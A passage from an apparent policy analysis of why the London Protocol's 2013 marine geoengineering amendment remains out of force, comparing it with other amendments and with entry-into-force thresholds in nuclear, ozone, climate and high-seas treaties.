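This dispute explains the failure of the 2024 resolution better than it explains the small number of acceptances. The United States defended commercial uses most openly, but the amendment does not need its consent. The United Kingdom, which is also sympathetic to new marine technologies, was the first to accept. China, which favoured control of these activities and a cautious approach, has not accepted. The Ocean Visions campaign came eleven years after the amendment was adopted and targeted a different text. Some parties may be staying out to protect their companies, but none has said so at these meetings.

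### What governments and companies do in the meantime

The delay is holding up Australia's new permit system. Because of domestic requirements, the changes to its legislation will not take effect until the amendment enters into force, which depends on 29 other governments that may never accept it. Australia told the 2024 meeting that in the meantime it will allow no commercial marine geoengineering in its waters and will authorise research on techniques outside annex 4 under other laws.

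Germany has not waited for the amendment to restrict marine geoengineering. In 2024 its national law forbade even research on every technique except ocean fertilization, and the government was preparing to bring selected further techniques under the rules for fertilization. A longer list of techniques would therefore legalize some research that is now forbidden in Germany, whereas it would restrict what people can do in a country with no rules.

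Norway and Germany have both accepted the amendment, but they appear to have handled the same experiment differently. In 2023 a company called Seafields, working with the American company Running Tide and Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute, put bales of seaweed into the sea from the German research ship *Polarstern*. The ship was in Norway's exclusive economic zone, and Norway appeared to have authorised the work. German law would have prohibited the project if it counted as marine geoengineering, and more than a year later the German permitting authority was still considering whether it did. The amendment would not have settled the matter even if it had been in force, because biomass is not in annex 4.

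In North America, projects go ahead under other permits or outside the dumping rules. The company Vesta placed olivine sand, an alkaline mineral, in the sea off North Carolina with authorisation under US water pollution law. In Canada, Planetary Technologies was in the second year of a three-year trial in Halifax Harbour, adding a hydroxide to the water to remove carbon dioxide. Canada's law on disposal at sea did not apply because the material came from an outfall on land.

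The delay should not be blamed for that second case. The London Convention and London Protocol's *Progress report from the Legal Intersessional Correspondence Group on Marine Geoengineering* (2023) concluded that releases by pipeline from land fall outside the amendment, although it left open whether the diffuser at the end of a pipe might count as a structure "at sea". Unless the parties decide that it does, a company could avoid the amendment by building its outlet on the shore, no matter how many states accept it.

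Some people closely involved with the treaty think it is working better than the number of acceptances suggests. Germany told the 2024 meeting that it considered the existing instruments "fit for purpose" for governing research. Harald Ginzky, who co-led the legal group for Germany, and the oceanographer Andreas Oschlies have argued that the regime already guides conduct without being in force. For example, a Canadian research group planning alkalinity experiments submitted a draft outline of its assessment using the framework in annex 5, although Canada has not accepted the amendment. Germany is modelling its new national rules on the 2013 text, and Australia says it allows no commercial projects.

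The influence is uneven, however. The compliance group observed in 2024 that not all parties were applying the Protocol's existing dumping rules to marine geoengineering in the same way, and suggested that the parties clarify them. The legal group also noted growing demand from project developers for authorisations or regulatory certainty, which non-binding guidance had evidently not provided. In October 2026 the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Marine Carbon Dioxide Removal Policy*, by Irina Marinov and Lillian Miller, proposed starting afresh with a new authority under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

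### Which explanations have the best evidence

More than one of the six explanations can be true, because different parties can have different reasons for not accepting the amendment. The protocol has 56 parties and 38 must accept the amendment, so 19 parties can keep it out of force by doing nothing.

The need for domestic legislation is the best-supported explanation. Denmark and South Africa both described it themselves, and Denmark accepted the amendment soon after its bill. This need convincingly explains why acceptance takes effort, but it does little to explain why capable governments have not made that effort in thirteen years.

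The next explanation is limited capacity, which delegations named as an obstacle to ratification. The reporting figures are consistent with this, but none of the evidence is specific to the 2013 amendment. Limited capacity also does not explain why some wealthy parties have not accepted it.

The resolutions and statements rank third among the explanations. It is well documented that they call for much the same restraint as the amendment, and Japan's legal point explains why a government can act without accepting it. But the claim that this has led any government not to accept is an inference, and the British and Japanese positions do not fit it well.

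The narrow and unsettled list ranks fourth among the reasons. The United Kingdom and Finland spoke of the drawbacks of changing a pending text, but few states had accepted the amendment even before that debate.

The lack of projects in most parties' waters ranks fifth among the explanations. It is plausible for many states, but no delegation has given it as a reason, and it does not predict which states accepted the amendment.

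Disagreement over commercial carbon removal is the least supported explanation. The disagreement certainly exists, but almost no evidence links it to any party's failure to accept the amendment.

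## Other amendments to the same treaty

The parties to the London Protocol have adopted three other amendments since the treaty entered into force in 2006. These amendments and the 2013 amendment share the same treaty and most of the same members, so comparing them makes the effect of the acceptance rule easier to see.

| Amendment | What it changed | Procedure | Position in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
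| 2006, storing carbon dioxide under the seabed | An existing annex | Opt-out | In force since February 2007 |
| 2009, exporting carbon dioxide for storage | Article 6 | Opt-in | 16 of the 38 acceptances needed |
| 2013, marine geoengineering | New article 6bis, new annexes 4 and 5 | Opt-in | 9 of the 38 acceptances needed |
| 2022, ending the dumping of sewage sludge | An existing annex | Opt-out | In force since January 2023 |

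### Two changes that took effect in 100 days

The Protocol allows parties to permit dumping only of materials listed in annex 1. The original list, as published by the UK Government, has seven entries, including dredged material, fish waste and sewage sludge. In 2006 the parties added carbon dioxide captured for storage under the seabed, and in October 2022 they removed sewage sludge.

Both changes went through article 22, the opt-out procedure for annexes. IMO must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting, and two-thirds of the parties present and voting must adopt it, just as for an amendment to the articles under article 21. The procedures differ mainly after adoption, when a party that does nothing is treated as accepting an annex amendment but not an article amendment. A government can declare within 100 days of adoption that it cannot accept an annex amendment "at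 that time", and can replace the declaration with an acceptance at any time.

Three parties used this option in 2022. The amendment took effect on 15 January 2023 for everyone except Canada, China and Finland, according to the London Convention and London Protocol's *Report of the Forty-Sixth Consultative Meeting and the Nineteenth Meeting* (2024). Asked about this in 2024, China said its domestic procedures were under way. Finland expected its parliament to approve the change in early 2025, and said it already prohibited the dumping of sewage sludge in its waters. Canada said it had deposited its acceptance in 2022. Global Affairs Canada's *Amendments to Annexes 1 and 2 of the 1996 Protocol* (2023), an entry in the country's treaty series, is consistent with that account.

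South Africa's position shows the difference between the two procedures most clearly. In 2024, it was still considering a single package of legislation for all the amendments. The 2022 amendment already bound it because it had not objected, while the 2013 amendment remained out of force because South Africa and other parties had not accepted it.

South Africa could also easily comply with the 2022 amendment before changing its law. South Africa told the meeting that it had never issued a permit for dumping sewage sludge and would not consider one in the meantime. The 2013 amendment would require more of a government, which would have to receive and assess applications and monitor the experiments.

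### Why the 2013 amendment could not use article 22

The parties could not reliably have regulated ocean fertilization by editing annex 1, because that annex applies only to dumping, and it was unclear whether fertilization counted as dumping. They therefore wrote a new article instead. In their resolution (printed in UK Government, 2014), they adopted the changes "in accordance with Article 21".

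Much of the detail is in the new annexes 4 and 5, but the parties could not use the faster procedure because new annexes also need the opt-in procedure. Without that rule, a majority at one meeting could put a major new duty into an annex and bind every party that did not object within 100 days.

Article 22 also requires changes to annexes 1 and 2 to be based on scientific or technical considerations, though the parties may take legal, social and economic factors into account. A state that joins the Protocol agrees to control dumping and knows that the list of permitted materials may change, but it does not agree to run a permit system for other activities. The opt-out amendments have therefore been smaller steps than the 2013 amendment, which may partly explain why they took effect faster.

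### The export amendment

The two amendments on carbon dioxide make a closer comparison. After the 2006 amendment, a party could permit storage under its own seabed. But article 6 still prohibited the export of waste for dumping at sea, so a country without suitable rock formations could not ship its carbon dioxide to a neighbour that had them. In 2009 the parties adopted an amendment to allow such exports. Like the 2006 amendment, it relaxed a restriction on carbon dioxide storage. But because it changed an article, two-thirds of the parties had to accept it, and nearly seventeen years later it had still not entered into force.

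*Amendment to Article 6 of the 1996 Protocol*, a page in the Dutch Treaty Database (Verdragenbank), listed sixteen acceptances of the export amendment in August 2026, when the 2013 amendment had nine. The export amendment is four years older, and it also had nine acceptances at the same age, in August 2022. Belgium, Switzerland, Australia, Croatia, Spain, France and Japan have accepted it since then.

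For its first thirteen years, the export amendment gained acceptances no faster than the marine geoengineering amendment, even though the export amendment has commercial value and the other restricts commerce. The commercial need may have come late. All the dated agreements on carbon dioxide transport that delegations described in 2024 were from 2023 or 2024, and acceptances of the export amendment became more frequent in the same period.

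Eight states have accepted both amendments. Since October 2024, France, Japan and Spain have joined the five parties that had accepted only the export amendment. This is further evidence that the 2013 amendment is a low priority even for governments that can complete the domestic procedure for accepting amendments.

The export amendment may even have helped the 2013 amendment gain acceptances. Finland, Estonia, Australia and Croatia each accepted both amendments on a single day. Finland and Croatia were joining the Protocol at the time, so they had reason to accept both at once. Estonia and Australia were already parties. They may have added the 2013 amendment to work they were doing on exports, or they may have wanted both equally.

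Even a government that wants to accept an amendment can be slow to do so. In late 2024 Germany told the other parties that it intended to deposit its acceptance of the export amendment within a month. According to a later passage in the report of the same meeting, Germany expected to finish its legislation by September 2025. As of August 2026, the Dutch database still did not list a German acceptance.

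### Exporting before entry into force

In 2019 the parties adopted a resolution allowing states to apply the export amendment provisionally. This lets them export carbon dioxide before two-thirds of the parties have accepted the amendment. A state that wants to do so deposits a declaration with IMO, makes an agreement or arrangement with the country that will receive the carbon dioxide, and notifies IMO of that agreement or arrangement.

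Dixon reports that by November 2025 twelve states had deposited declarations and there were ten bilateral agreements, many of them with Norway. Norway's Northern Lights project, which stores carbon dioxide under the seabed, had begun operating, and IEAGHG told the 2025 meeting that the decision on provisional application had made the project possible. Landlocked Switzerland can store its carbon dioxide under the sea only by exporting it, and its delegation called the amendment "an absolute necessity".

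States can choose which of their territories the arrangement covers. Denmark excluded Greenland and the Faroe Islands, and the United Kingdom applies the amendment provisionally in only four of the ten territories to which it extended its acceptance. By the 2024 meeting, Denmark had agreements with five countries but had notified IMO of only one. The Netherlands described its own three arrangements as non-binding.

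Canada warned that governments might be satisfied with provisional application of the 2013 amendment and never accept it, but there is no sign that provisional application discouraged acceptance of the export amendment. Six states accepted the export amendment in the ten years before the 2019 resolution and ten in the seven years after, though growing demand for storage probably explains much of the increase. All twelve states that had deposited declarations by November 2025 have also accepted the amendment.

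Nobody has done the same for the 2013 amendment, partly because of the legal difference in Japan's 2023 text. Governments needed the other parties' agreement to start exporting carbon dioxide early, but they can restrict their own operators without anyone's agreement.

Another difference is that a carbon dioxide deal between Denmark and Norway is useful to both even if no other country takes part, while an agreement between them to restrict ocean fertilization would do little about a project that a company launched from a third country. The value of the restriction depends mostly on who else joins, and the states most willing to apply it provisionally are probably the ones whose conduct worries the others least.

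No industry is asking for the 2013 amendment either. Companies planning to ship carbon dioxide had a direct interest in amending article 6. Companies that want to sell carbon credits from ocean fertilization would gain nothing from rules that allow authorities to approve only research. Some developers of other techniques want regulatory certainty, but annex 4 does not list their techniques.

Provisional application could still be worthwhile for the nine states that have accepted the 2013 amendment. It would give them legal duties towards one another, which their national laws alone do not.

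### When states contest the opt-out rule itself

A dispute over shipping emissions shows the risk of trying to use opt-out rules for an expensive and divisive measure. Without that example, the record of the 2006 and 2022 amendments might suggest that drafters should use such rules wherever they can.

The Net-Zero Framework is a proposed set of IMO rules that would limit the greenhouse gas intensity of ships' fuel and make ships pay for emissions above the limits. IMO members planned to add it to Annex VI of MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships. The responsible committee approved the draft in April 2025 and called an extraordinary session for October to adopt it.

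According to IMO, under the usual opt-out procedure, two-thirds of the Annex VI parties present and voting must adopt an amendment. It then enters into force after at least sixteen months unless a third of the parties, or parties with half of world tonnage, object. SOLAS has a similar rule.

In October 2025 some delegations proposed that the framework should instead require explicit acceptance, an opt-in rule. The drafting group put both versions into the text, according to the *IMO MEPC/ES.2 Meeting Summary* (2025) by LISCR, the company that runs Liberia's ship registry. The opt-in version required acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, together representing at least half of world tonnage.

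With 108 parties, and leaving tonnage aside, 36 objections would stop the framework under the opt-out version. Under the opt-in version, 37 parties could stop it by staying silent. The numbers are almost identical, so the dispute was about which side would have to act. A government has to decide to object and do so on record, but it can fail to accept without doing either.

The draft also contained fixed dates that assumed entry into force sixteen months after adoption, as the shipowners' association BIMCO notes in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025). Explicit acceptance would probably have taken much longer, so some requirements might have applied from dates that had already passed. BIMCO adds that IMO had used the opt-out procedure for MARPOL and SOLAS amendments for fifty years.

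The meeting was close to voting on which version to use when Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, and the session stopped for a year. *Marine environment protection committee*, a summary by the ship certifier Bureau Veritas, describes the challenge to the opt-out procedure as the issue that made the divisions clear. CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt net zero framework* reports that China and India voted for the delay, while Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea abstained.

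An adjournment needs only a simple majority, whereas adoption needs two-thirds. The opt-out rule could not help the framework's supporters because it applies only once an amendment has been adopted. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* notes that even if the framework had narrowly passed, states with more than half of registered tonnage could have overturned it by objecting in writing.

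The adjournment also delayed some uncontroversial changes to the same annex as the framework, including stricter air pollution rules for ships in the Northeast Atlantic. DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* lists these rules among the business of the October session. IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026) reports that the committee adopted them in spring 2026. The committee did not adopt the framework at that time.

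When the committee met again from 30 November to 4 December 2026, it did not vote on the framework. It used the day reserved for the extraordinary session to continue its ordinary meeting. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that, before the meeting, several delegations had argued that mandatory payments fell outside Annex VI. IMO's legal division had earlier advised that the parties could decide to include them. The delegations' objection goes further than asking for explicit acceptance, because if payments do not belong in the annex, its amendment procedure cannot be used for them.

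Members instead approved an outline for a new text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes it as weaker than the framework. The outline replaces the two sets of emission targets with a single set that would split in two at an unspecified later date. It also lets companies comply by investing in cleaner shipping, possibly at a profit, rather than paying into a fund. The new rules would enter into force in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned, and negotiations continue in April 2027.

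Most countries supported the framework's basic design, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez defended the decision not to vote, saying that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make the later work on guidelines and verification harder (Gao, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, 2026).

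The United States and Saudi Arabia oppose mandatory carbon pricing and would have fought it under any procedure, so the acceptance rule was not the main cause of this deadlock. But the rule made the adoption vote matter more, because a government that lost would have had to object formally to stay out. Governments that adopted the 2013 amendment took no such risk, because they could vote for it and then do nothing. Under an opt-out rule, some of them might have opposed it or insisted on a weaker text.

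### How much the comparison can isolate

The best evidence for the effect of the default rule comes from the 2006 and 2009 amendments. Both relax the treaty's rules on carbon dioxide storage, yet the 2006 amendment took effect in 100 days and the 2009 amendment is still 22 acceptances short. It seems unlikely that two-thirds of the parties object to carbon dioxide exports, and most have probably never had a reason to consider them. Procedure is not the only difference between the amendments, though, since sending waste to another country raises concerns that storing it at home does not.

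Comparing the 2009 and 2013 amendments shows the effect of demand most clearly because both follow the same procedure. Each needs acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and neither is close. But governments with carbon dioxide to export had a reason to find another route, and they obtained what they needed through one resolution and a series of bilateral deals.

Comparing any two of the amendments does not isolate the effect of cost or controversy. Like the 2013 amendment, the 2022 amendment restricts what people may put in the sea, but it removed one item from an existing list, and at least two parties were not using that item. The parties have never used the opt-out procedure for anything as demanding as a new permit system, so their record cannot show how many would have objected to one.

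An opt-out rule would very probably have brought the 2013 amendment into force by the end of January 2014, if the parties had still adopted it. But the rule would not have given them the laws and staff to run permit systems. Given the poor record of reporting on dumping permits, many of the parties bound only because they had not opted out might have done little to carry out the amendment.

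## Nuclear, ozone, climate and high seas treaties with other thresholds

In 2013 the parties to the London Protocol could not choose a threshold for their amendment, because the Protocol already required acceptance by two-thirds of them. Governments drafting a new treaty can set their own threshold, and seven treaties on nuclear weapons, the ozone layer, the climate and the high seas show what they have chosen since 1968. Six of the seven are in force. The exception is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which was adopted thirty years ago.

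| Treaty | Threshold | Adopted | In force | Wait | Share of the activity covered at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 named states and 40 others | July 1968 (opened for signature) | March 1970 | 1 year 8 months | 3 of the 5 states that had tested nuclear weapons |
| Montreal Protocol | 11 states or regional organisations with two-thirds of 1986 consumption | September 1987 | January 1989 | 1 year 3 months | At least two-thirds of consumption |
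| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named states | September 1996 | No | 30 years so far | None |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 parties, with 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | December 1997 | February 2005 | 7 years 2 months | 62% of those emissions |
| Paris Agreement | 55 parties with 55% of global emissions | December 2015 | November 2016 | 11 months | At least 55% of global emissions |
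| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 50 states | July 2017 | January 2021 | 3 years 6 months | No nuclear warheads |
| High Seas Treaty | 60 states | June 2023 | January 2026 | 2 years 7 months | Not measured |

These waiting times do not show which kind of threshold brings a treaty into force fastest, because there are only seven treaties, they deal with very different subjects, and their drafters chose each threshold with some idea of who was likely to join. Kyoto and Paris have almost the same threshold, yet Kyoto took eight times as long to enter into force. The cases are more useful for seeing how each threshold gave particular states the power to keep a treaty from entering into force.

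### Naming the states a treaty needs

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) aims to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons. Article IX required ratification by the three depositaries (the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union) and forty other signatories before the treaty could enter into force. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force on 5 March 1970, the day the United States and the Soviet Union deposited their instruments of ratification.

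This named-state threshold was easy to meet because the three named states wanted the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union had written much of it. France and China also had nuclear weapons but were not on the list, so they could not delay the treaty's entry into force by staying out. Both joined in 1992. All five states now belong to the treaty, and they reaffirmed their commitment to it in *P5 Joint Statement on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, issued fifty years after the treaty's signature.

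The test-ban treaty has a much longer list. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the treaty text, in which parties undertake "not to carry out any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that the treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states in its Annex 2 have ratified it. Those states were listed regardless of whether they supported a ban.

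India told the Conference on Disarmament in 1996 that it could not join a consensus on the draft Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. According to the UN disarmament office's *History of the Treaty*, India considered the entry-into-force provision unprecedented and contrary to customary international law. It also objected that the nuclear powers had not committed to eliminating their weapons by a fixed date. Australia then took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September 1996. Entry into force therefore required ratification by a state that had already refused to support the treaty.

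Thirty-five of the 44 states have ratified the treaty. UNODA lists the other nine as China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Russia ratified it in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023, citing the American failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. This raised the number of missing ratifications from eight to nine. A 2025 joint statement published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs expressed regret over the Russian withdrawal and the lack of progress among the listed states for many years.

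Other states have kept joining, but their ratifications do not count towards the threshold. *Tonga ratifies CTBT completing treaty universalisation*, from CTBTO, the organisation preparing to run the treaty, counts 188 signatories and 179 ratifications, 144 of them from states not on the list. Under the London Protocol, by contrast, any party's acceptance counts towards the required two-thirds.

A shorter list might not have helped. If the drafters had required ratification only by the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises, the test ban would still lack China, Russia and the United States. The main difference from the NPT is that the states most important to the test ban have been unwilling to ratify it.

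The test ban's drafters planned for delay. If the treaty was not in force three years after it opened for signature, a majority of the ratifying states could ask for a conference on how to speed up ratification. UNODA reports that states held thirteen of these conferences between 1999 and 2023. The conferences can encourage the remaining states to ratify, but they cannot remove a state from the list or let the willing states bring the treaty into force without it, as the 2001 cocoa agreement allowed.

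### Counting states, whoever they are

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a fixed threshold of fifty ratifications. It entered into force 90 days after the fiftieth, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. Project Ploughshares' *Five things to know about the nuclear ban treaty* reports that 122 states adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017 and that Honduras became the fiftieth to ratify it on 24 October 2020. The treaty has been in force since 22 January 2021.

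The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed fifty ratifications to enter into force. None had to come from a nuclear-armed state, and no such state has joined. Evans, in a thesis on the treaty, finds that every nuclear-armed state has vigorously opposed it. If entry into force had required ratification by those states, or by states holding a set share of the world's warheads, the treaty would almost certainly not be in force. The drafters accepted that it would not bind the nuclear-armed states at first so that they could not block it.

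The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons had 75 parties and 26 further signatories at the end of November 2026, together a majority of the world's countries, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). The article also reports that more than 12,000 nuclear warheads remain and that the total is likely to grow.

The High Seas Treaty's threshold is also a number of states, but its subject is less concentrated in a few countries. The treaty protects marine life in waters beyond national jurisdiction, which make up about two-thirds of the ocean. It also requires governments to assess the environmental effects of certain activities they plan there, which makes it the most similar of the seven to the 2013 amendment. Under article 68, it entered into force 120 days after the sixtieth instrument of consent (*High seas*, 2026).

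Governments adopted the high seas treaty on biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction (BBNJ) on 19 June 2023, after nearly two decades of talks. Palau was the first to ratify, in January 2024, according to IISD's *With 60 ratifications, BBNJ Agreement to enter into force in January 2026*. On 19 September 2025 Morocco and Sierra Leone brought the number of ratifications to 61, and the treaty entered into force on 17 January 2026.

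Those 61 made up less than a third of the UN's 193 members. A two-thirds threshold would have required 129 ratifications, more than twice as many as the treaty had. The treaty already had 145 signatures in September 2025, so many governments had shown support without completing ratification. The threshold of 60 let it enter into force before they finished.

This is some evidence that a two-thirds rule can delay a marine treaty with wide support, but it does not show that a lower threshold would have made the 2013 amendment effective. Sixty states ratified the High Seas Treaty in about twenty months, whereas nine have accepted the amendment in nearly thirteen years. The High Seas Treaty also offered governments more than restrictions, including ways to create marine protected areas and share benefits from marine genetic resources.

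The high seas treaty could reach sixty ratifications without the states that have the most ships or the largest research fleets. It can begin with protected areas and shared research, so their absence matters less than it would for a treaty whose value depends on every major operator accepting the same limit.

### Counting consumption of ozone-depleting substances

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 to reduce the production and use of ozone-depleting chemicals. Under Article 16, the Protocol would enter into force on 1 January 1989 if by then it had eleven ratifications, covering two-thirds of consumption of these chemicals, and its 1985 parent convention was in force. The Protocol met these conditions and entered into force on that date.

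Eleven states with low consumption could not have brought the treaty into force on their own, and a single state could have blocked it only if it accounted for more than a third of global use. The threshold alone cannot explain why the treaty entered into force quickly, because limits on trade with non-parties and other features of the treaty also encouraged states to join, and industry was developing substitutes for the main chemicals.

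The Protocol also shows that an amendment can set its own threshold. The 1985 convention sets a default of two-thirds of the parties for amendments to its protocols but allows exceptions. In October 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which reduces hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. It required twenty ratifications, whereas two-thirds of the Protocol's 197 parties would have been 132. It entered into force on 1 January 2019, the earliest date its terms allowed.

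Like the 2013 amendment, the Kigali Amendment binds only the parties that consent to it. Its low threshold let the first twenty parties begin applying it without waiting for more than a hundred others. Article 21 of the London Protocol does not similarly allow an amendment to set a lower threshold for itself.

### How the Kyoto Protocol came to depend on Russia

The Kyoto Protocol, adopted on 11 December 1997, gave industrialised countries individual limits on their greenhouse gas emissions. According to the UN Treaty Collection's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*, it would enter into force ninety days after at least 55 parties had joined, including industrialised countries that together accounted for at least 55 per cent of all industrialised countries' 1990 emissions.

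The UNFCCC, the UN climate convention, published the official figures for this calculation. They total 13,728,306 gigagrams (about 13.7 billion tonnes) of carbon dioxide. The United States accounted for 36.1 per cent, Russia for 17.4 per cent and Japan for 8.5 per cent.

No country could block the Protocol alone, because that would have taken more than 45 per cent. But two large countries could. In 2001 President George W. Bush withdrew American support, which left at most 63.9 per cent:

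100 − 36.1 = 63.9

Without Russia as well, the maximum fell below the threshold:

63.9 − 17.4 = 46.5

The United States' refusal alone gave Russia this power. The remaining countries accounted for 63.9 per cent of emissions, so countries with 86 per cent of that share had to ratify to reach the 55 per cent threshold. Lowering the threshold to 50 per cent would not have removed Russia's veto, because without Russia and the United States the other countries accounted for only 46.5 per cent.

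Japan and Germany could also have blocked the Protocol. The countries other than the United States and Japan had 55.3 per cent, just enough for entry into force, but that included 2.1 per cent from Australia, which stayed out until December 2007. Without the United States and Australia, a refusal by Japan would have left 53.2 per cent, and a refusal by Germany 54.4 per cent. Germany ratified in May 2002 and Japan in June 2002. Russia had more bargaining power because it was still undecided after they had committed.

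Combining the UNFCCC's emissions figures with the ratification dates in the UN Treaty Collection shows how the total grew.

| Date | Ratifications | Share of counted emissions |
|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2002 | Iceland became the 55th party | 2.5% |
| 31 May 2002 | The 15 EU members, Norway and Slovakia had joined | 27.4% |
| 4 June 2002 | Japan | 36.0% |
| 19 December 2002 | Seven more countries with counted emissions had joined, including Canada and Poland | 44.1% |
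| 9 July 2003 | Switzerland | 44.4% |
| 18 November 2004 | Russia | 61.8% |

When the Kyoto Protocol reached 55 parties, only three of them (the Czech Republic, Iceland and Romania) counted towards its emissions condition. A threshold based only on the number of parties would have been met with 2.5 per cent of the relevant emissions covered, although the EU and Japan joined within the next two weeks. The emissions condition ensured much wider coverage but delayed entry into force by two and a half years.

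From July 2003 the Protocol needed another 10.6 percentage points, and only Russia or the United States could supply them. Russia ratified on 18 November 2004, and the Protocol entered into force ninety days later, on 16 February 2005. An encyclopedia entry, *Kyoto Protocol*, gives the share covered as 61.6 per cent. Adding the rounded percentages in the official table, instead of the emissions, produces that slightly lower figure.

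The official table covered only the 34 industrialised countries that had submitted their first national reports by the day of adoption. Ukraine had a target under the Protocol but was not among them, so its ratification in April 2004 raised the number of parties but not the emissions share. The table also left out emissions and absorption from land use and forests because countries had reported them in different ways.

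### What Russia gained

Russia obtained a generous target in 1997, before the American withdrawal made Russian consent indispensable. Under the targets in the UNFCCC text of the Kyoto Protocol, Russia could emit as much as in 1990, while the EU had to cut emissions by 8 per cent, the United States by 7 per cent and Japan by 6 per cent. Russian industry had contracted sharply after the Soviet collapse, and carbon dioxide emissions per person were about 30 per cent lower in 1995 than in 1990. Russia could therefore expect to meet its target without new cuts and have emission rights left to sell.

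Russia gained more after the United States withdrew. According to the *Kyoto Protocol* entry, the parties agreed at Bonn in July 2001 on rules that let countries sell spare emission rights and count a limited amount of carbon absorbed by forests. At Marrakesh that November, they raised Russia's limit for forest management credits from 17.63 million to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. Russia had asked for the increase, and the other parties needed it to ratify.

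Russia also linked Kyoto to trade. In May 2004 it agreed with the EU on the terms of its entry into the World Trade Organization. President Vladimir Putin said the EU's flexibility would help Russia move faster towards ratifying Kyoto. The two negotiations clearly affected each other, though Putin did not describe ratification as a condition of the deal.

The American withdrawal gave Russia more power over the treaty's entry into force, and therefore more influence over its rules. But it also removed the country that would probably have bought the most emission rights, so Russia had less reason to expect large profits from selling its surplus.

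A weighted threshold can thus become a named-state threshold without anyone amending the text. The drafters made no particular country's consent essential, but one large country's refusal made another's consent necessary in practice. That country was free to wait, so the remaining governments had to offer it concessions. Some of those concessions made the emission limits easier to meet, so the agreement that entered into force was weaker.

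### Why Paris was faster with almost the same threshold

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015. Under article 21, it would enter into force thirty days after ratification by at least 55 parties to the climate convention that together produced an estimated 55 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions. Unlike Kyoto's threshold, this one also counted developing countries' emissions.

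This spread the power to block the agreement more widely. According to figures the UN climate secretariat compiled for the purpose, China produced about 20 per cent of global emissions and the United States about 18 per cent. If both had refused to join, the other countries could still have reached 62 per cent. If Russia had also refused, the rest would have fallen short of the threshold by only about half a percentage point.

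China and the United States joined the Paris Agreement on 3 September 2016. On 5 October, the European Union, several of its members and Canada took the parties' share of global greenhouse gas emissions past the required 55 per cent, and the agreement entered into force on 4 November.

Paris was easier for governments to join than Kyoto, which probably mattered more than the different way of counting emissions. Paris lets each government set its own emissions target and does not legally oblige it to achieve that target. President Barack Obama could join without Senate approval. Kyoto's targets were binding and applied only to industrialised countries. Five months before governments adopted Kyoto, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any such agreement that did not also commit developing countries to limits in the same period.

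A threshold also applies only to a treaty's entry into force. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not end merely because the number of parties falls below the number needed for entry into force, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, but the agreement would remain in force even if the remaining parties produced less than 55 per cent of global emissions. The Kyoto Protocol likewise stayed in force for the other parties after Canada left in 2012.

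A high threshold can delay a treaty's entry into force until large participants join, but it cannot stop them from leaving later. Drafters who want them to stay therefore need to make continued membership worthwhile.

### Being in force and changing conduct

Governments may change their conduct before a treaty enters into force, afterwards or not at all. The EU spent years preparing for the Kyoto Protocol's limits before they were binding, and started its emissions trading system on 1 January 2005, about six weeks before the protocol entered into force.

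The prohibition treaty shows that a treaty can be in force and still have little legal effect on the states that matter most to its aim. It bans possessing nuclear weapons, but none of its parties has any. South Africa, whose ambassador presided over the treaty's first review conference in 2026, had dismantled its arsenal decades before the treaty existed. The treaty does create some practical duties, since its parties must help people harmed by the use or testing of nuclear weapons.

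Supporters of the nuclear ban treaty hope to influence nuclear-armed states by making the weapons less acceptable. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that when the review conference ended on 4 December 2026, the parties adopted a declaration that called nuclear deterrence a "fallacy" and urged all other states to join. Any influence on nuclear-armed states would be hard to measure, and there is little sign of it so far in the size and modernisation of their arsenals.

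A treaty rule can also bind states outside the treaty if it becomes customary international law, as Chatham House, a London research institute, notes. This generally requires widespread state practice and a belief among states that the law requires it. NATO members said in 2017 that they would not accept any argument that the prohibition treaty contributed to such a rule. In April 2026 NATO (2026) repeated that the treaty does not change its members' legal obligations on nuclear weapons. With every nuclear-armed state opposed, a customary ban that binds them seems very unlikely in the near future.

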